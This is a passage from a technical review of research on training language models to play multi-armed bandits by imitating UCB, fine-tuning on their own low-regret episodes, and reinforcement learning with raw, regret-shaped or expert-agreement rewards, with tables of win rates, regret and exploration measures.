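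Their score is a win rate, the share of all its comparisons with other agents that an agent wins. An agent wins a comparison on a task if its total reward over the 30 runs is significantly higher than the other agent's, at the 5% level of a t-test. An inconclusive comparison doesn't count as a win.

| Agent | History in the prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, untrained | Raw | 27.7% |
| Flash, untrained | Summarized | 34.8% |
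| Flash, trained on the easy task | Raw | 54.5% |
| Flash, trained on the hard task | Raw | 65.6% |
| Flash, trained on the easy task | Summary with UCB values | 10.4% |
| Flash, trained on the hard task | Summary with UCB values | 28.3% |
| Pro, untrained | Summarized | 60.0% |
| UCB | | 90.6% |

After training on raw histories from the hard task, Flash overtook the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro but stayed well behind UCB. Training on the hard task worked better than training on the easy one, but difficulty may not be the only reason, since the hard dataset contained 50,000 decisions and the easy one 15,000. Some skill carried over from easy tasks to hard ones. After training on the five-armed task, Flash had a win rate of 48.4% on hard tasks with 20 arms, compared with 34.0% for untrained Flash with a summary.

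The failure of the runs with summaries is harder to explain. The prompt gave the model each arm's average and exploration bonus, so it only had to add two numbers per arm and pick the largest sum. Yet training on these prompts did not improve Flash. (The paper labels the 28.3% run inconsistently, in one place as a plain summary.) Nie and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning benefits from the richer information in the full list of pulls, but UCB's choices depend only on the counts and averages, so the full list adds nothing that would help predict them. Chen and colleagues did train successfully on summaries, but their models write out the sums before answering.

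On contextual bandits, Nie and colleagues found the reverse. In these tasks the best arm depends on information that changes every round, in this case a film viewer's profile. The expert was LinUCB, a version of UCB that predicts rewards from such information. Fine-tuned Flash had a win rate of 28.6% with raw histories and 89.3% when the prompt included the expert's values, close to LinUCB's 96.4%. Raw histories are much harder to use here because the agent would have to use them to estimate how each viewer's tastes affect the ratings.

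Win rates compare rewards, so we can't tell from them whether the fine-tuned models kept exploring. Nie and colleagues measured best-arm frequency and the share of pulls on the least-used arm, but their tables give these measures only for untrained models and UCB. On Bernoulli tasks, for example, untrained Flash with a summary pulled the best arm 10.7% of the time over 1,000 rounds, compared with 65.0% for UCB.

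They also fitted each agent's regret with a formula that has a logarithmic term and a linear term. Stuck episodes should raise the linear term. In these fits, the fine-tuned Flash models had sublinear regret, although fewer models of any kind did on the hard tasks. This evidence is indirect, because the logarithmic term has a free exponent. With an exponent of 5, that term would still grow by 70% between rounds 500 and 1,000, while linear regret would double.

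Schmied and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning matters. They built two datasets of 32,000 UCB episodes each, one with worked calculations and one without. Each dataset contains 1.6 million decisions, at 50 per episode, which is almost 50 times as many as Chen and colleagues used. Training on either dataset brought the model's regret to about UCB's level. The paper plots these results beside its results for Gemma 2 2B on ten-armed Gaussian tasks. With enough examples, then, a small model can match UCB on familiar tasks without writing out its calculations.

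Prompting achieved less in the same study, even with the much larger Gemma 2 27B, which usually calculated the UCB values correctly but then did not choose the untried arm with the highest value. But 50 rounds are too few to show whether the fine-tuned model explores as UCB does.

Chen and colleagues tested their supervised models for longer. The table shows the ones trained and tested on Gaussian tasks.

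| Agent | Average reward, 50 rounds | 300 rounds | Best-arm frequency, 50 rounds | 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| 7B before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 45.4% | 63.1% |
| 7B after training | 0.92 | 1.05 | 69.4% | 81.3% |
| 3B before training | 0.39 | 0.43 | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| 3B after training | 0.92 | 1.04 | 69.7% | 80.8% |

The 3B model gained the most. Before training, it hardly improved after round 50; afterwards, it performed as well as the 7B model. Of the methods Chen and colleagues used to train the 3B model, imitation gave the lowest regret on nearly every task. The lead over UCB in the table is too small to be meaningful over 64 episodes.

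The trained 7B model also matched UCB's balance of exploring and exploiting almost exactly. Its greedy frequency over 50 rounds was 83.5%, compared with 83.3% for UCB, and it abandoned the best arm by round 150 in four of 64 episodes, compared with three for UCB.

### Arithmetic outside the training data

A model that carries out the UCB calculation should be able to play any bandit, because the formula is the same for all of them. This held for the 7B model trained on Gaussian tasks, which agreed with UCB at a high rate on every kind of task in the study. The 7B model trained on Bernoulli tasks did so only on other Bernoulli tasks, and it consistently performed badly on Gaussian ones. The 3B model failed in the same way on tasks with negative rewards.

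Every average in the Bernoulli training data lies between 0 and 1, so the model first encountered negative averages on Gaussian tasks. It often got sums with negative numbers wrong and then did not act on the results of its own calculation. Chen and colleagues counted how often the 7B model picked an arm other than the one it had just valued highest. They used three Gaussian tasks that differ only in the centre of the distribution from which the arm means are drawn. The two middle columns below follow from that distribution, which has a variance of 3.

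| Centre of the arm means | Arms with a negative mean | Arms with a mean between 0 and 1 | Picks that contradict the model's own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 72% | 16% | 89% |
| 0 | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| +1 | 28% | 22% | 44% |

An agent that picked one of the five arms at random would contradict its own calculated values 80% of the time. The calculation therefore had almost no influence on the model's choice at a centre of 0, and the model did worse than chance at −1.

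The table also suggests that the minus sign is the main problem, rather than unfamiliar numbers in general. The Bernoulli data contain no averages below 0 or above 1, and the tasks centred on 0 and +1 have the same share of arms in that familiar range. If unfamiliarity alone were the cause, the two tasks should produce contradictions at about the same rate, but the rate is much lower at +1. Unfamiliar size may still contribute, because 44% is a high rate.

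Chen and colleagues see this as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task damages abilities the model already had. That is plausible, but they don't report the base model's error rate on the same sums. Forgetting how to add also wouldn't explain why the model ignores the sums it has written. In the training replies, the named arm always had the highest value, so the loss could not distinguish a model that reads the answer off its calculation from one that guesses it from the history. The two would usually agree on Bernoulli tasks but might differ when an average is negative, though nobody has tested this.

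Training on the Gaussian tasks would prevent much of the damage, since their data already contains both positive and negative averages. Chen and colleagues also propose mixing math exercises into the training data, but they did not test this.

A second failure appears even on the tasks the model was trained on. Chen and colleagues compared the UCB values written by the Gaussian-trained 7B model with the correct ones, round by round. The error jumps at round 51, just after the longest history in the training data, although the correct values don't jump there. For an arm with ten pulls, the bonus changes by less than 0.001 when total pulls go from 50 to 51. The jump in error suggests that the model had memorized the logarithms of totals up to 50 instead of calculating them.

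The jump has no visible effect on the reward. The figures above imply that the model pulled the best arm in about 84% of rounds 51 to 300, slightly more often than UCB. Late in an episode, the leading arm is usually so far ahead that a wrong bonus makes no difference. The bonus matters when a neglected arm's value comes close to the leader's, which is when UCB would go back to it. An error there could make the model miss the return or go back too early, but either would happen too rarely to change the average much.

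### Training on the model's own best episodes

Many real tasks lack a good expert algorithm, like UCB, to imitate. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the expert with the model's own best play, in a method called iterative regret-minimization fine-tuning. In each iteration, the model plays several episodes on each of many bandits, at temperature 1 so that the episodes differ. A program calculates the regret of every episode and keeps the few with the lowest regret on each bandit. The model then trains on everything it wrote in those episodes, including its reasoning, with the ordinary next-token loss. The updated model plays the next round of episodes.

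The program needs the arms' true mean rewards to calculate regret, but only during training. The method requires no hand-written template for the reasoning, and it works through a company's fine-tuning service as well as on open models.

Park and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer that takes in and outputs only numbers, three open models (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The bandit training used three arms, 25 rounds and Gaussian rewards. The language models received the whole dialogue so far, including their own earlier reasoning, because summaries led to overfitting after the first few iterations. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers framed the bandits as invented business and healthcare scenarios, such as a software company choosing between a subscription, a one-time purchase and a free basic version. GPT-4o mini gave a probability for each option, while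 the open models named one arm.

The tests used longer episodes than the training. They also used a different reward distribution (Gamma) for the two open models shown here.

| Model and test | Worst regret before | Worst regret after | UCB's worst regret | Growth exponent before and after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 50 rounds | 194.76 | 172.36 | 41.35 | 0.76 → 0.68 | 0.280 |
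| Qwen3-8B, 100 rounds | 228.37 | 186.66 | 55.39 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.280 |
| GPT-4o mini, 100 rounds | 173.10 | 143.90 | 226.57 | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.089 |

All the changes go in the right direction, but the evidence is weak. The p-values come from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of final regret before and after training, and none is significant at the usual 5% level. Each worst-regret figure comes from a single episode. After training, the open models' worst episodes still had three to four times the regret of UCB's worst.

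The growth exponent is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of the round, and a value below 1 should mean that regret grows more slowly than linearly. It's a poor test for agents that get stuck on a suboptimal arm, because they can score well on it. In the experiments with the one-layer transformer, the Greedy algorithm's exponent was 0.594, lower and therefore better than the trained transformer's 0.652. Greedy's average regret eventually becomes linear, but over 100 rounds the heavy losses of the first few pulls bend the curve enough to lower the exponent.

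Selecting episodes by regret can also favor lucky choices, even when regret is calculated from the true means to remove the effect of lucky rewards. Take the arms from the first section, with means 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and a 25-round episode. A careful agent that tries each arm three times and then stays with the best has a regret of 2.1. A reckless agent that commits to an arm at random and never leaves it has a regret of 0, 5 or 12.5, which averages 5.8. The careful agent does much better on average, but the reckless agent produces the episode with the lowest regret. If the reckless agent plays ten episodes on the same bandit, the chance that at least one has zero regret is 98%.

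Training on that episode can teach the model to stay with whichever arm it picked first, but not which arm to pick first on the next bandit, where the means are new. The problem gets worse with more episodes per bandit and stricter selection, until the training data contains only episodes that pull the best arm in every round. If the program scores the model's choices by the sampled rewards instead of the true means, as Park and colleagues say experiments may do, the noise adds a second kind of luck.

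Park and colleagues prove that imitating the best choices in hindsight can produce a sound algorithm, known as Follow-the-Regularized-Leader. But the proof is for a simplified one-layer model in a full-information task, where the agent sees the rewards of all the options after every round. The agent therefore doesn't need to explore, and a lucky choice doesn't change what it sees. In a bandit, an episode that commits early contains no information about the other arms, so the proof doesn't apply. Some of the method's clearest gains also came on full-information tasks. Gemma 2 9B's average regret fell from 28.47 to 12.05 with uniformly distributed rewards, though it hardly changed with Gaussian ones.

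In practice, selection is less extreme than in this argument. An episode that samples the arms briefly and settles on the right one also has low regret, and it may well be the best of a small batch. Selecting for low regret can also help a model that explores too much. Before training, GPT-4o mini kept spreading its choices almost evenly over the three options, but afterwards it started broadly and then narrowed its choices.

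Park and colleagues report fewer suffix failures counted from early rounds for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, meaning that fewer episodes went almost entirely without the best arm. This is evidence against the worry that the models learned to commit blindly. For GPT-4o mini, they also report failures on bandits whose means drift over time, counting only the last two or three rounds of each episode. The failure rate stayed at 22% in one setting, rose from 18% to 22% in another and fell from 32% to 18% in the third. These figures are weak evidence about early commitment, because an agent can miss the best arm for two or three rounds without having abandoned it. A more direct check would be to count how many of the episodes kept for training never tried all three arms.

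## Reinforcement learning on the bandit's reward and on regret

Reinforcement learning uses all of a model's episodes, whereas fine-tuning on the best ones discards the rest. It needs only a numerical score for each reply. Chen and colleagues tested two scores derived from the bandit. In raw-reward RL, the score is the random reward from the arm the model pulled. In regret-shaped RL, the score depends on that arm's true mean reward. Both methods brought the 7B model close to UCB's average reward on Gaussian tasks, but the 3B model remained far below it.

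### One training iteration

Each iteration starts with 64 new bandits. The model plays 50 rounds on each at temperature 1, writing up to 1,024 tokens per reply. PPO then updates the weights using the resulting 3,200 replies in batches of 128. After 500 iterations, the model has played 32,000 bandits and made 1.6 million choices, about 50 times as many as the supervised training data contained.

Only the last token of each reply receives a reward. To assign credit to each token, PPO trains a second network, the critic, alongside the model. The critic estimates the discounted reward still to come at any point in the text. A token's advantage is roughly the discounted reward actually received from that point on, minus the critic's estimate.

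Chen and colleagues discount future rewards by a factor of 0.95 from one round to the next. They use a factor of 1.0 within a reply, so a token's distance from the end of the reply doesn't reduce its credit. A single factor of 0.95 per token would not work, because over a 200-token reply it would shrink the next round's reward to less than a ten-thousandth of its value.

A second coefficient, also 0.95 between rounds, controls how far the advantage relies on rewards observed later and how far on the critic's estimates. With these settings, the advantage of token $j$ in round $t$ simplifies to

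$$\hat{A}_{t,j} = r_t + 0.95\,V(o_{t+1}) - V(h_{t,j}) + \sum_{k \ge 1} 0.9025^k \left[r_{t+k} + 0.95\,V(o_{t+k+1}) - V(o_{t+k})\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $V$ the critic's estimate, $o_t$ the prompt, and $h_{t,j}$ the prompt plus the reply up to that token. The factor 0.9025 is 0.95 × 0.95. All the tokens of one reply share every term except the critic's estimate at their own position.

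The first three terms show how an exploratory pull can receive credit immediately. Suppose the critic's estimate rises from 12 before the reply to 13 after the result, because the result adds information about the arms. Even if the pull's reward is only 0.2, these terms add up to 0.2 + 0.95 × 13 − 12 = 0.55. The calculation also includes an estimate for round 51, so training treats the 50 rounds as the start of an endless episode.

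PPO limits each change in a token's probability by maximizing the average of

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho, 0.8, 1.2)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, raising it above 12% brings no further gain. With a negative advantage, the same holds for lowering it below 8%. Rare choices therefore need time to become common. At 20% growth per iteration, a token would need about 22 iterations to go from 1% to 50%, and its advantage would have to stay positive throughout.

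An invalid reply scores 0 in regret-shaped RL. Raw rewards can be negative, so in raw-reward RL Chen and colleagues subtract 0.5 for an invalid reply instead. They leave out the usual penalty for drifting from the base model, which they found unnecessary without a learned reward model. They save the model every 100 iterations and study the version with the lowest average regret.

### Why credit is hard to assign

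Exploratory pulls are the hardest to credit, because their benefit comes through later rewards, which also depend on noise and on the model's other choices.

A rough calculation suggests that reward noise can hide the benefit of early exploration. With the weights above, the advantage of an early reply in the Gaussian tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.3 from reward noise. Suppose an exploratory pull raises every later reward by an average of only 0.01, because one extra pull usually changes nothing. If the critic hasn't yet learned to recognize the better history, the benefit adds up to 0.09. Training would have to average over about 2,500 comparable replies before the benefit reached twice its standard error. An iteration contains 3,200 replies, and only some of them are exploratory.

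A good critic would shorten this process, because its estimate would rise as soon as the model had useful information. But the critic has to learn to make that estimate from the same noisy rewards.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* argues that an agent trained only to maximize reward can still learn to explore. This requires an environment with recurring structure, an agent with memory, and the ability to assign credit over long horizons. The bandit tasks here meet the first two conditions, since the arms stay the same for a whole episode and the prompt records past pulls. They may not meet the third, because the rewards are so noisy.

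### A reward computed from the true means

Regret-shaped RL replaces the random reward with

$$\tilde{r}_t = \frac{\mu_{a_t} - \min_i \mu_i}{\mu^* - \min_i \mu_i}$$

so the best arm always scores 1, the worst always scores 0, and the others fall in between. (The paper labels this method both RL-STR and RL-STG.) For the three Bernoulli arms from the first section, the scores are as follows.

| Arm | True mean | Raw reward | Regret-shaped reward |
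|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 in 70% of pulls, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 in 50% of pulls, otherwise 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 in 20% of pulls, otherwise 0 | 0 |

In the ten-pull episode, A gave a reward of 0 on its only pull and B gave a reward of 1 on its first. Raw-reward RL would score the pull of B higher, although A is the better arm. Regret-shaped RL correctly scores A higher, giving it 1 and B 0.6. The score for the whole episode is 5.8, which is the number of rounds (10) minus 4.2, the regret of 2.1 divided by the range of 0.5.

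The main gain is that the score no longer contains the noise of the individual reward. In a five-armed Gaussian training task, the best arm's mean is on average about 0.67 higher than the second-best arm's. With that gap, if each arm were pulled once, the second-best arm would give the higher reward about 32% of the time.

Subtracting the lowest mean also removes differences in overall reward level between bandits. Some bandits give high rewards whichever arm the model chooses, and the critic has no information at the start of an episode to identify them. Some variance remains because the prompt still shows the noisy rewards, and an unlucky early reward still affects the model's later choices.

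Computing the score requires the true mean of the chosen arm and the highest and lowest true means in the bandit. A simulator has these numbers because it created the bandit. A company testing five advertisements doesn't know their true click rates, and if it did, it wouldn't need to explore. The score can therefore train a model only in simulation, although the trained model can play real bandits.

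### Whether shaping changes the best policy

Chen and colleagues write that this reward lowers variance but in theory leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Two of the three changes it makes to the raw reward have this property.

Replacing the random reward with the arm's mean does not change any policy's expected return, because the two are equal on average for any history and choice of arm. Subtracting a constant from each reward within a bandit lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, because every policy makes the same number of pulls. Neither change affects how policies rank, even if the constant differs between bandits or rewards are discounted.

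Dividing by the range is different. For a single bandit it only changes the unit of measurement, and the ranking of policies stays the same. But the model learns one policy for all bandits, and training maximizes the average score across them. Ignoring the discount, that average is

$$T - \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{\text{Regret}_b(T)}{R_b}\right]$$

where $R_b$ is the range of means in bandit $b$. One unit of regret costs 0.5 in a bandit with a range of 2 and 5 in a bandit with a range of 0.2. The second bandit therefore counts ten times as much per unit of regret. If the agent knew which bandit it was playing, this wouldn't matter, because it could play each one optimally. An agent that has to work this out from noisy rewards must trade off performance on one against performance on the other.

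In one example, two kinds of two-armed Gaussian bandit are equally common, with ranges of 2 and 0.2 and a noise variance of 1. An agent pulls each arm $n$ times, then stays with the arm that has the higher average reward through round 50. Its expected regret is $R\left[n + (50 - 2n)\,\Phi\left(-R\sqrt{n/2}\right)\right]$, where $R$ is the range and the $\Phi$ term is the probability of picking the wrong arm.

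| Test pulls per arm | Regret, range 2 | Regret, range 0.2 | Average regret | Average of regret ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Two test pulls per arm give the lowest average regret, but three give the best average score under regret-shaped RL. Regret shaping therefore changes the best rule, so the claim is false for a distribution of bandits. An agent that adapts its testing to what it sees could reduce the conflict between the two objectives, but it can't remove the conflict while it still can't tell the two kinds of bandit apart.

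In this example shaping favors more exploration, because the bandit with the narrow range needs more testing. It can also favor less exploration. If the three arms have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, the penalty for settling on the second-best arm is 0.5 per round. If the worst arm has a mean of −4 instead, the penalty is only 0.1, even though the two best arms are no easier to tell apart.

The effect in the actual training was probably moderate. When five means are drawn from a standard normal distribution, their range falls between about 1.0 and 3.9 90% of the time, so the weights of most bandits differ by a factor of less than four. Fewer than one bandit in 10,000 has a range below 0.2. Dividing by the same number for every bandit would have avoided the problem and removed just as much of the reward noise, but Chen and colleagues don't report testing this.

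### Results for the 3B and 7B models

The table shows the models trained and tested on five-armed Gaussian tasks. For comparison, UCB averaged a reward of 0.91 over 50 rounds and 1.04 over 300.

| Model | Average reward, 50 rounds | 300 rounds | Best-arm frequency, 50 rounds | 300 rounds | Greedy frequency, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 45.4% | 63.1% | 48.7% |
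| 7B, raw reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 61.1% | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| 7B, regret-shaped | 0.84 | 1.01 | 63.7% | 81.1% | 83.7% |
| 3B before training | 0.39 | 0.43 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 85.9% |
| 3B, raw reward | 0.41 | 0.69 | 31.5% | 49.1% | 81.0% |
| 3B, regret-shaped | 0.51 | 0.75 | 39.3% | 56.9% | 77.7% |

The 7B model learned from both rewards. Most of its remaining gap to UCB came from the first 50 rounds. After that, going by the figures, it pulled the best arm in about 84% of rounds with either reward, slightly more often than UCB. Its written reasoning settled into a template, usually comparing the arms' average rewards and picking the highest. When it did explore, it wrote about the uncertainty in its estimates of the arms, sometimes with a calculation like UCB's.

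The advantage of shaping is less clear. For the 7B model, it is 0.03 in average reward over 50 rounds and nothing over 300. Chen and colleagues report only one trained model per reward, so a gap that small could come from chance differences between training runs. The gap is larger for the 3B model. Chen and colleagues also say shaping speeds up training on noisy tasks, but their learning curves don't include raw-reward RL, so readers can't check whether shaping is faster.

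Shaping made little difference when training used Bernoulli tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lower variance of the rewards, since the two methods would be nearly the same without noise. The variance is lower in absolute terms, averaging about 0.17 compared with 1 for the Gaussian tasks, but the means are also closer together. Relative to the variance of the means, the Bernoulli noise is twice as large as the Gaussian noise, so by this explanation shaping should have helped at least as much as it did with Gaussian tasks. The scale of the rewards may matter in some other way, for instance because Gaussian rewards are unbounded and the critic has to fit them.

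Both versions of the 7B model also handled ten arms, where the base model stopped improving early. On unfamiliar kinds of reward, they varied more in their worst episodes than models trained on UCB's choices. On harder tasks, where the means lay between 0 and 1 and the noise was high, all the trained models did poorly and the order of the two versions reversed, with raw-reward RL slightly ahead. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to a greedy bias the models had learned on less noisy tasks.

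In regret-shaped training with two, three and five arms, the 7B model picked the best arm more often as training went on. The 3B model started at about the same level or higher with two and three arms, but it hardly improved. Chen and colleagues conclude that small models struggle to learn from task rewards because these rewards require credit assignment over many rounds.

That can't be the whole explanation, since the 7B model had the same rewards and horizon. The base 7B model also explored a lot early in an episode and then became greedier, while the base 3B model started greedy and explored more later, so training had fewer early exploratory pulls to strengthen in the 3B model. Training steadily reduced the 7B model's exploration, while the 3B model's exploration first increased and then declined.

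Chen and colleagues' table suggests that the 3B model's gains over 300 rounds were substantial, although they describe the gains as small. With the shaped reward, its best-arm frequency rose from 32.7% to 56.9%. Nearly all of that improvement came after round 50, beyond the length of the training episodes, so learning curves based on 50-round episodes would show little of it.

### Training Gemma 2 on raw rewards

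Schmied and colleagues had earlier trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 on raw rewards and compared them with the untrained 27B version. They also tried LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, on the 9B and 27B models, but it didn't improve their decisions enough.

| | Chen and colleagues | Schmied and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training bandits | 64 new ones per iteration | 16 at a time from a pool of 512 |
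| Number of arms | 5 | 5, 10 or 20 |
| Gaussian means | Normal, variance 1 | Uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Noise variance, main setting | 1 | 1 |
| History in the prompt | Summarized | Raw |
| Horizon in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Longest reply | 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Credit for later rewards | Critic and discounting | Sum of later rewards, no critic |
| Penalty for leaving the base model | No | Yes |

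The tasks Schmied and colleagues used are much noisier than the Gaussian training tasks of Chen and colleagues. Their means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of about 0.08, and the noise variance is twelve times as large. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, the two variances are equal. Schmied and colleagues also trained on the same pool of bandits repeatedly, for 30,000 updates of 128 choices each, or about 150 episodes per bandit. To guard against memorization, they tested on bandits outside the pool, and they averaged their results over three random seeds.

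Training lowered the 2B model's regret with 5, 10 and 20 arms and at all three noise levels tested. On contextual bandits with film recommendations, the untrained models did little better than random choice, while the trained 2B model did about as well as LinUCB.

The evidence on the 9B model conflicts. The main text of the ICLR version says that training lowered its regret, but the appendix says that the untrained 9B model did better than the trained one in the main comparison. Schmied and colleagues suggest that training made the model explore more and that 50 rounds were too few for the extra exploration to improve its results. They don't report the trained 9B model's coverage or test it over a longer horizon, so this explanation is a guess.

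Schmied and colleagues report coverage, the share of arms the model tried, for the 2B model. With ten arms, coverage was 40% before training. It was lower after 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 it had risen to 52%, which still left almost half of the arms untried. With 20 arms, coverage rose by 13 percentage points. Adding a bonus for untried arms produced a larger increase.

The early dip means the length of training can change the conclusion. A study that stopped at 10,000 updates would have found that reinforcement learning reduces exploration. Chen and colleagues trained for 500 iterations, or about 12,500 batches of 128 if PPO used each reply once. Their learning rate was much lower and their models and tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't show that longer training would have restored exploration in Qwen 2.5. Nobody has reported a longer run of their experiment.

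The two studies' models started from different points, which may explain why the studies seem to disagree about whether training on rewards increases exploration. Before training, the base 7B version of Qwen 2.5 spread its pulls widely and Gemma 2 2B explored too little. Training made the Qwen model greedier and made Gemma try more arms. The 3B version of Qwen 2.5 also started out greedy, and its greedy frequency over 50 rounds fell from 85.9% to 81.0% with raw rewards and to 77.7% with shaped ones. Coverage and greedy frequency measure different things, however, since a model can try more arms at the start and still give up on the best one too soon.

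Training also weakened the 2B model's tendency to repeat its most frequent choice. In histories with up to ten repetitions of one pull, the share of choices going to the most frequent arm fell from 70% to 35%. Most of the difference went to arms that were neither the most frequent nor the greedy one, whose share rose from 8% to 35%. That could be useful exploration or just less predictable choices. The bias was still strong after many repetitions.

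Schmied and colleagues also say that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, the failure to act on a correct calculation. They measured the gap only in the untrained 27B model, because the smaller models had trouble computing UCB values in the required format. Their data therefore don't show whether training narrowed the gap.

The benefit of training depended heavily on written reasoning. When the 2B model had to answer without reasoning, training on ten-armed tasks barely brought it up to the level of the untrained model with reasoning. In their April 2025 preprint, Schmied and colleagues also tested four limits on reply length. With 16 or 64 tokens, the model learned to fit in some reasoning and a valid answer, because invalid answers carried a penalty of 5, but the reasoning was too short to help.

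Doubling the usual reply limit from 256 to 512 tokens lowered the 2B model's regret to about the level of the trained 9B model. Its replies grew longer during training, which suggests that it learned to use the extra tokens. Doubts about the trained 9B model make this comparison less impressive. Longer replies make training much slower, because the model reasons afresh in every round. At 500 tokens per reply, a 50-round episode can take 25,000 tokens. Schmied and colleagues found that generating replies could take up most of the training time.

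## Rewarding agreement with an expert algorithm

With both raw-reward and regret-shaped RL, the model has to learn that exploring increases reward many rounds later. Chen and colleagues also tested a reward that removes this delay by rewarding the model whenever it makes the choice UCB would make. Trained this way on Gaussian tasks, the 7B model did slightly better than UCB on average. But it used a formula that only resembles UCB's and lacks the term that eventually brings an agent back to an arm it has stopped choosing.

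### How the reward works

In expert-agreement RL, a program runs UCB (again with $C = 0.5$) on the history in the model's prompt and compares the two choices:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = a^{\text{UCB}}(o_t) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An invalid reply also scores 0. The bandit still returns its random reward, but that number is only added to the history and doesn't affect the score. For example, an exploratory pull that returns −1.5 scores 1 if UCB would have made it.

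UCB's choice depends only on the current history, so the model can match it without planning ahead. Chen and colleagues therefore set the discount factor between rounds to 0, along with the second coefficient that carries credit across rounds. The long advantage formula in the previous section then shrinks to

$$\hat{A}_{t,j} = r_t - V(h_{t,j})$$

where the critic's estimate $V$ is now the chance that the reply will end in a match. If the critic puts that chance at 70%, a match has an advantage of 0.3 and a miss has an advantage of −0.7.

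Rewarding agreement makes credit much easier to assign. The score is immediate and always the same for a given history and arm, so noise doesn't obscure the value of an exploratory pull. The agreement reward also doesn't require the true means, because UCB uses only the history. Unlike regret-shaped RL, it could therefore be used to train a model on real bandits.

### How it differs from copying text

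Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on UCB's own histories, with a fixed target text for each reply. In expert-agreement RL, the model gets feedback on the histories that its own choices produce, including those that follow a mistake. Any valid reply that ends with the arm UCB would choose scores 1, whatever reasoning comes before it.

Other methods fall between these two. *LeAct* (2026) has the model write several lines of reasoning for an expert's known action, scores them, and fine-tunes the model on the selected ones. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the model write its own thinking before each step of a solution and rewards each step according to its similarity to the expert's. The bandit reward gives no such partial credit, so choosing the arm UCB ranked a close second earns the same reward as choosing the worst arm.

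The all-or-nothing score also restricts the choice of expert. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021), which Chen and colleagues cite for this approach, proves that reinforcement learning with a fixed reward can recover a deterministic expert's behavior. It also describes how the method fails when the expert acts at random.

In the three-arm example from the first section, Thompson Sampling would choose B with probability 11/15 after the opening pulls, and A and C with probability 2/15 each. A model rewarded for matching it would do best by choosing B every time, which removes the exploration. The next-token loss in supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the expert's. *LeAct* goes further and trains on the expert's whole distribution of actions. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in principle because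 their expert, UCB, is deterministic, but a weaker form may return when the model can't calculate UCB's choice exactly.

### Results on Gaussian tasks

The table shows the models trained and tested on five-armed Gaussian tasks.

| Agent | Average reward, 50 rounds | 300 rounds | Best-arm frequency, 50 rounds | 300 rounds | Greedy frequency, 50 rounds | 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 67.7% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 95.4% |
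| 7B, expert agreement | 0.92 | 1.05 | 70.7% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 97.0% |
| 3B, expert agreement | 0.81 | 0.95 | 60.2% | 71.2% | 81.7% | 89.0% |

The 3B model learned far more from this reward than from the regret-shaped one, which brought it to only 0.51 over 50 rounds. This fits the view that much of its difficulty lay in assigning credit over many rounds. It still fell short of the 0.92 it reached through supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with the reinforcement learning process itself.

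The 7B model beats UCB by only 0.01 in average reward. It has a larger lead in best-arm frequency, five percentage points over 300 rounds, but this result comes from one trained model and 64 episodes. The greedy frequencies are more informative when expressed as non-greedy pulls per episode.

| Agent | Non-greedy pulls, rounds 1–50 | Rounds 51–300 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.0 | 0 |
| UCB | 8.4 | 5.5 |
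| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| 7B, expert agreement | 7.3 | 1.7 |

The counts for rounds 1–50 include the opening pull of each arm. The supervised model made about as many non-greedy pulls as UCB in both periods. The model trained on agreement made about one fewer than UCB in the first 50 rounds and less than a third as many afterwards. It also abandoned the best arm more often than UCB did.

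### Why agreement favours greedy play

The reward is highest for a model that reproduces UCB exactly, but a much simpler rule scores nearly as well. UCB picks the greedy arm in 83.3% of its first 50 pulls, and its five opening pulls, one for each arm, make up another 10%. A rule that makes the same opening pulls and is greedy from then on would match UCB in about 93% of the situations UCB encounters in those rounds, and in about 97% over 300 rounds.

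Learning when to explore therefore adds at most about 7% to the score during training. To earn that gain, the model has to predict when UCB will go back to an arm, which depends on logarithms, square roots and often small differences between sums. If the model can only estimate that UCB has a 30% chance of exploring in a given situation, it scores best by choosing the greedy arm every time. A model that can't do the arithmetic reliably is in much the same position as one imitating a random expert, even though UCB's choice isn't random.

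Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation. As an episode goes on, UCB's bonuses shrink and the arms' average rewards largely determine its choices, so rewarding imitation becomes nearly the same as rewarding exploitation. They argue that the model finds it easier to pick the greedy arm than to learn the teacher's full rule.

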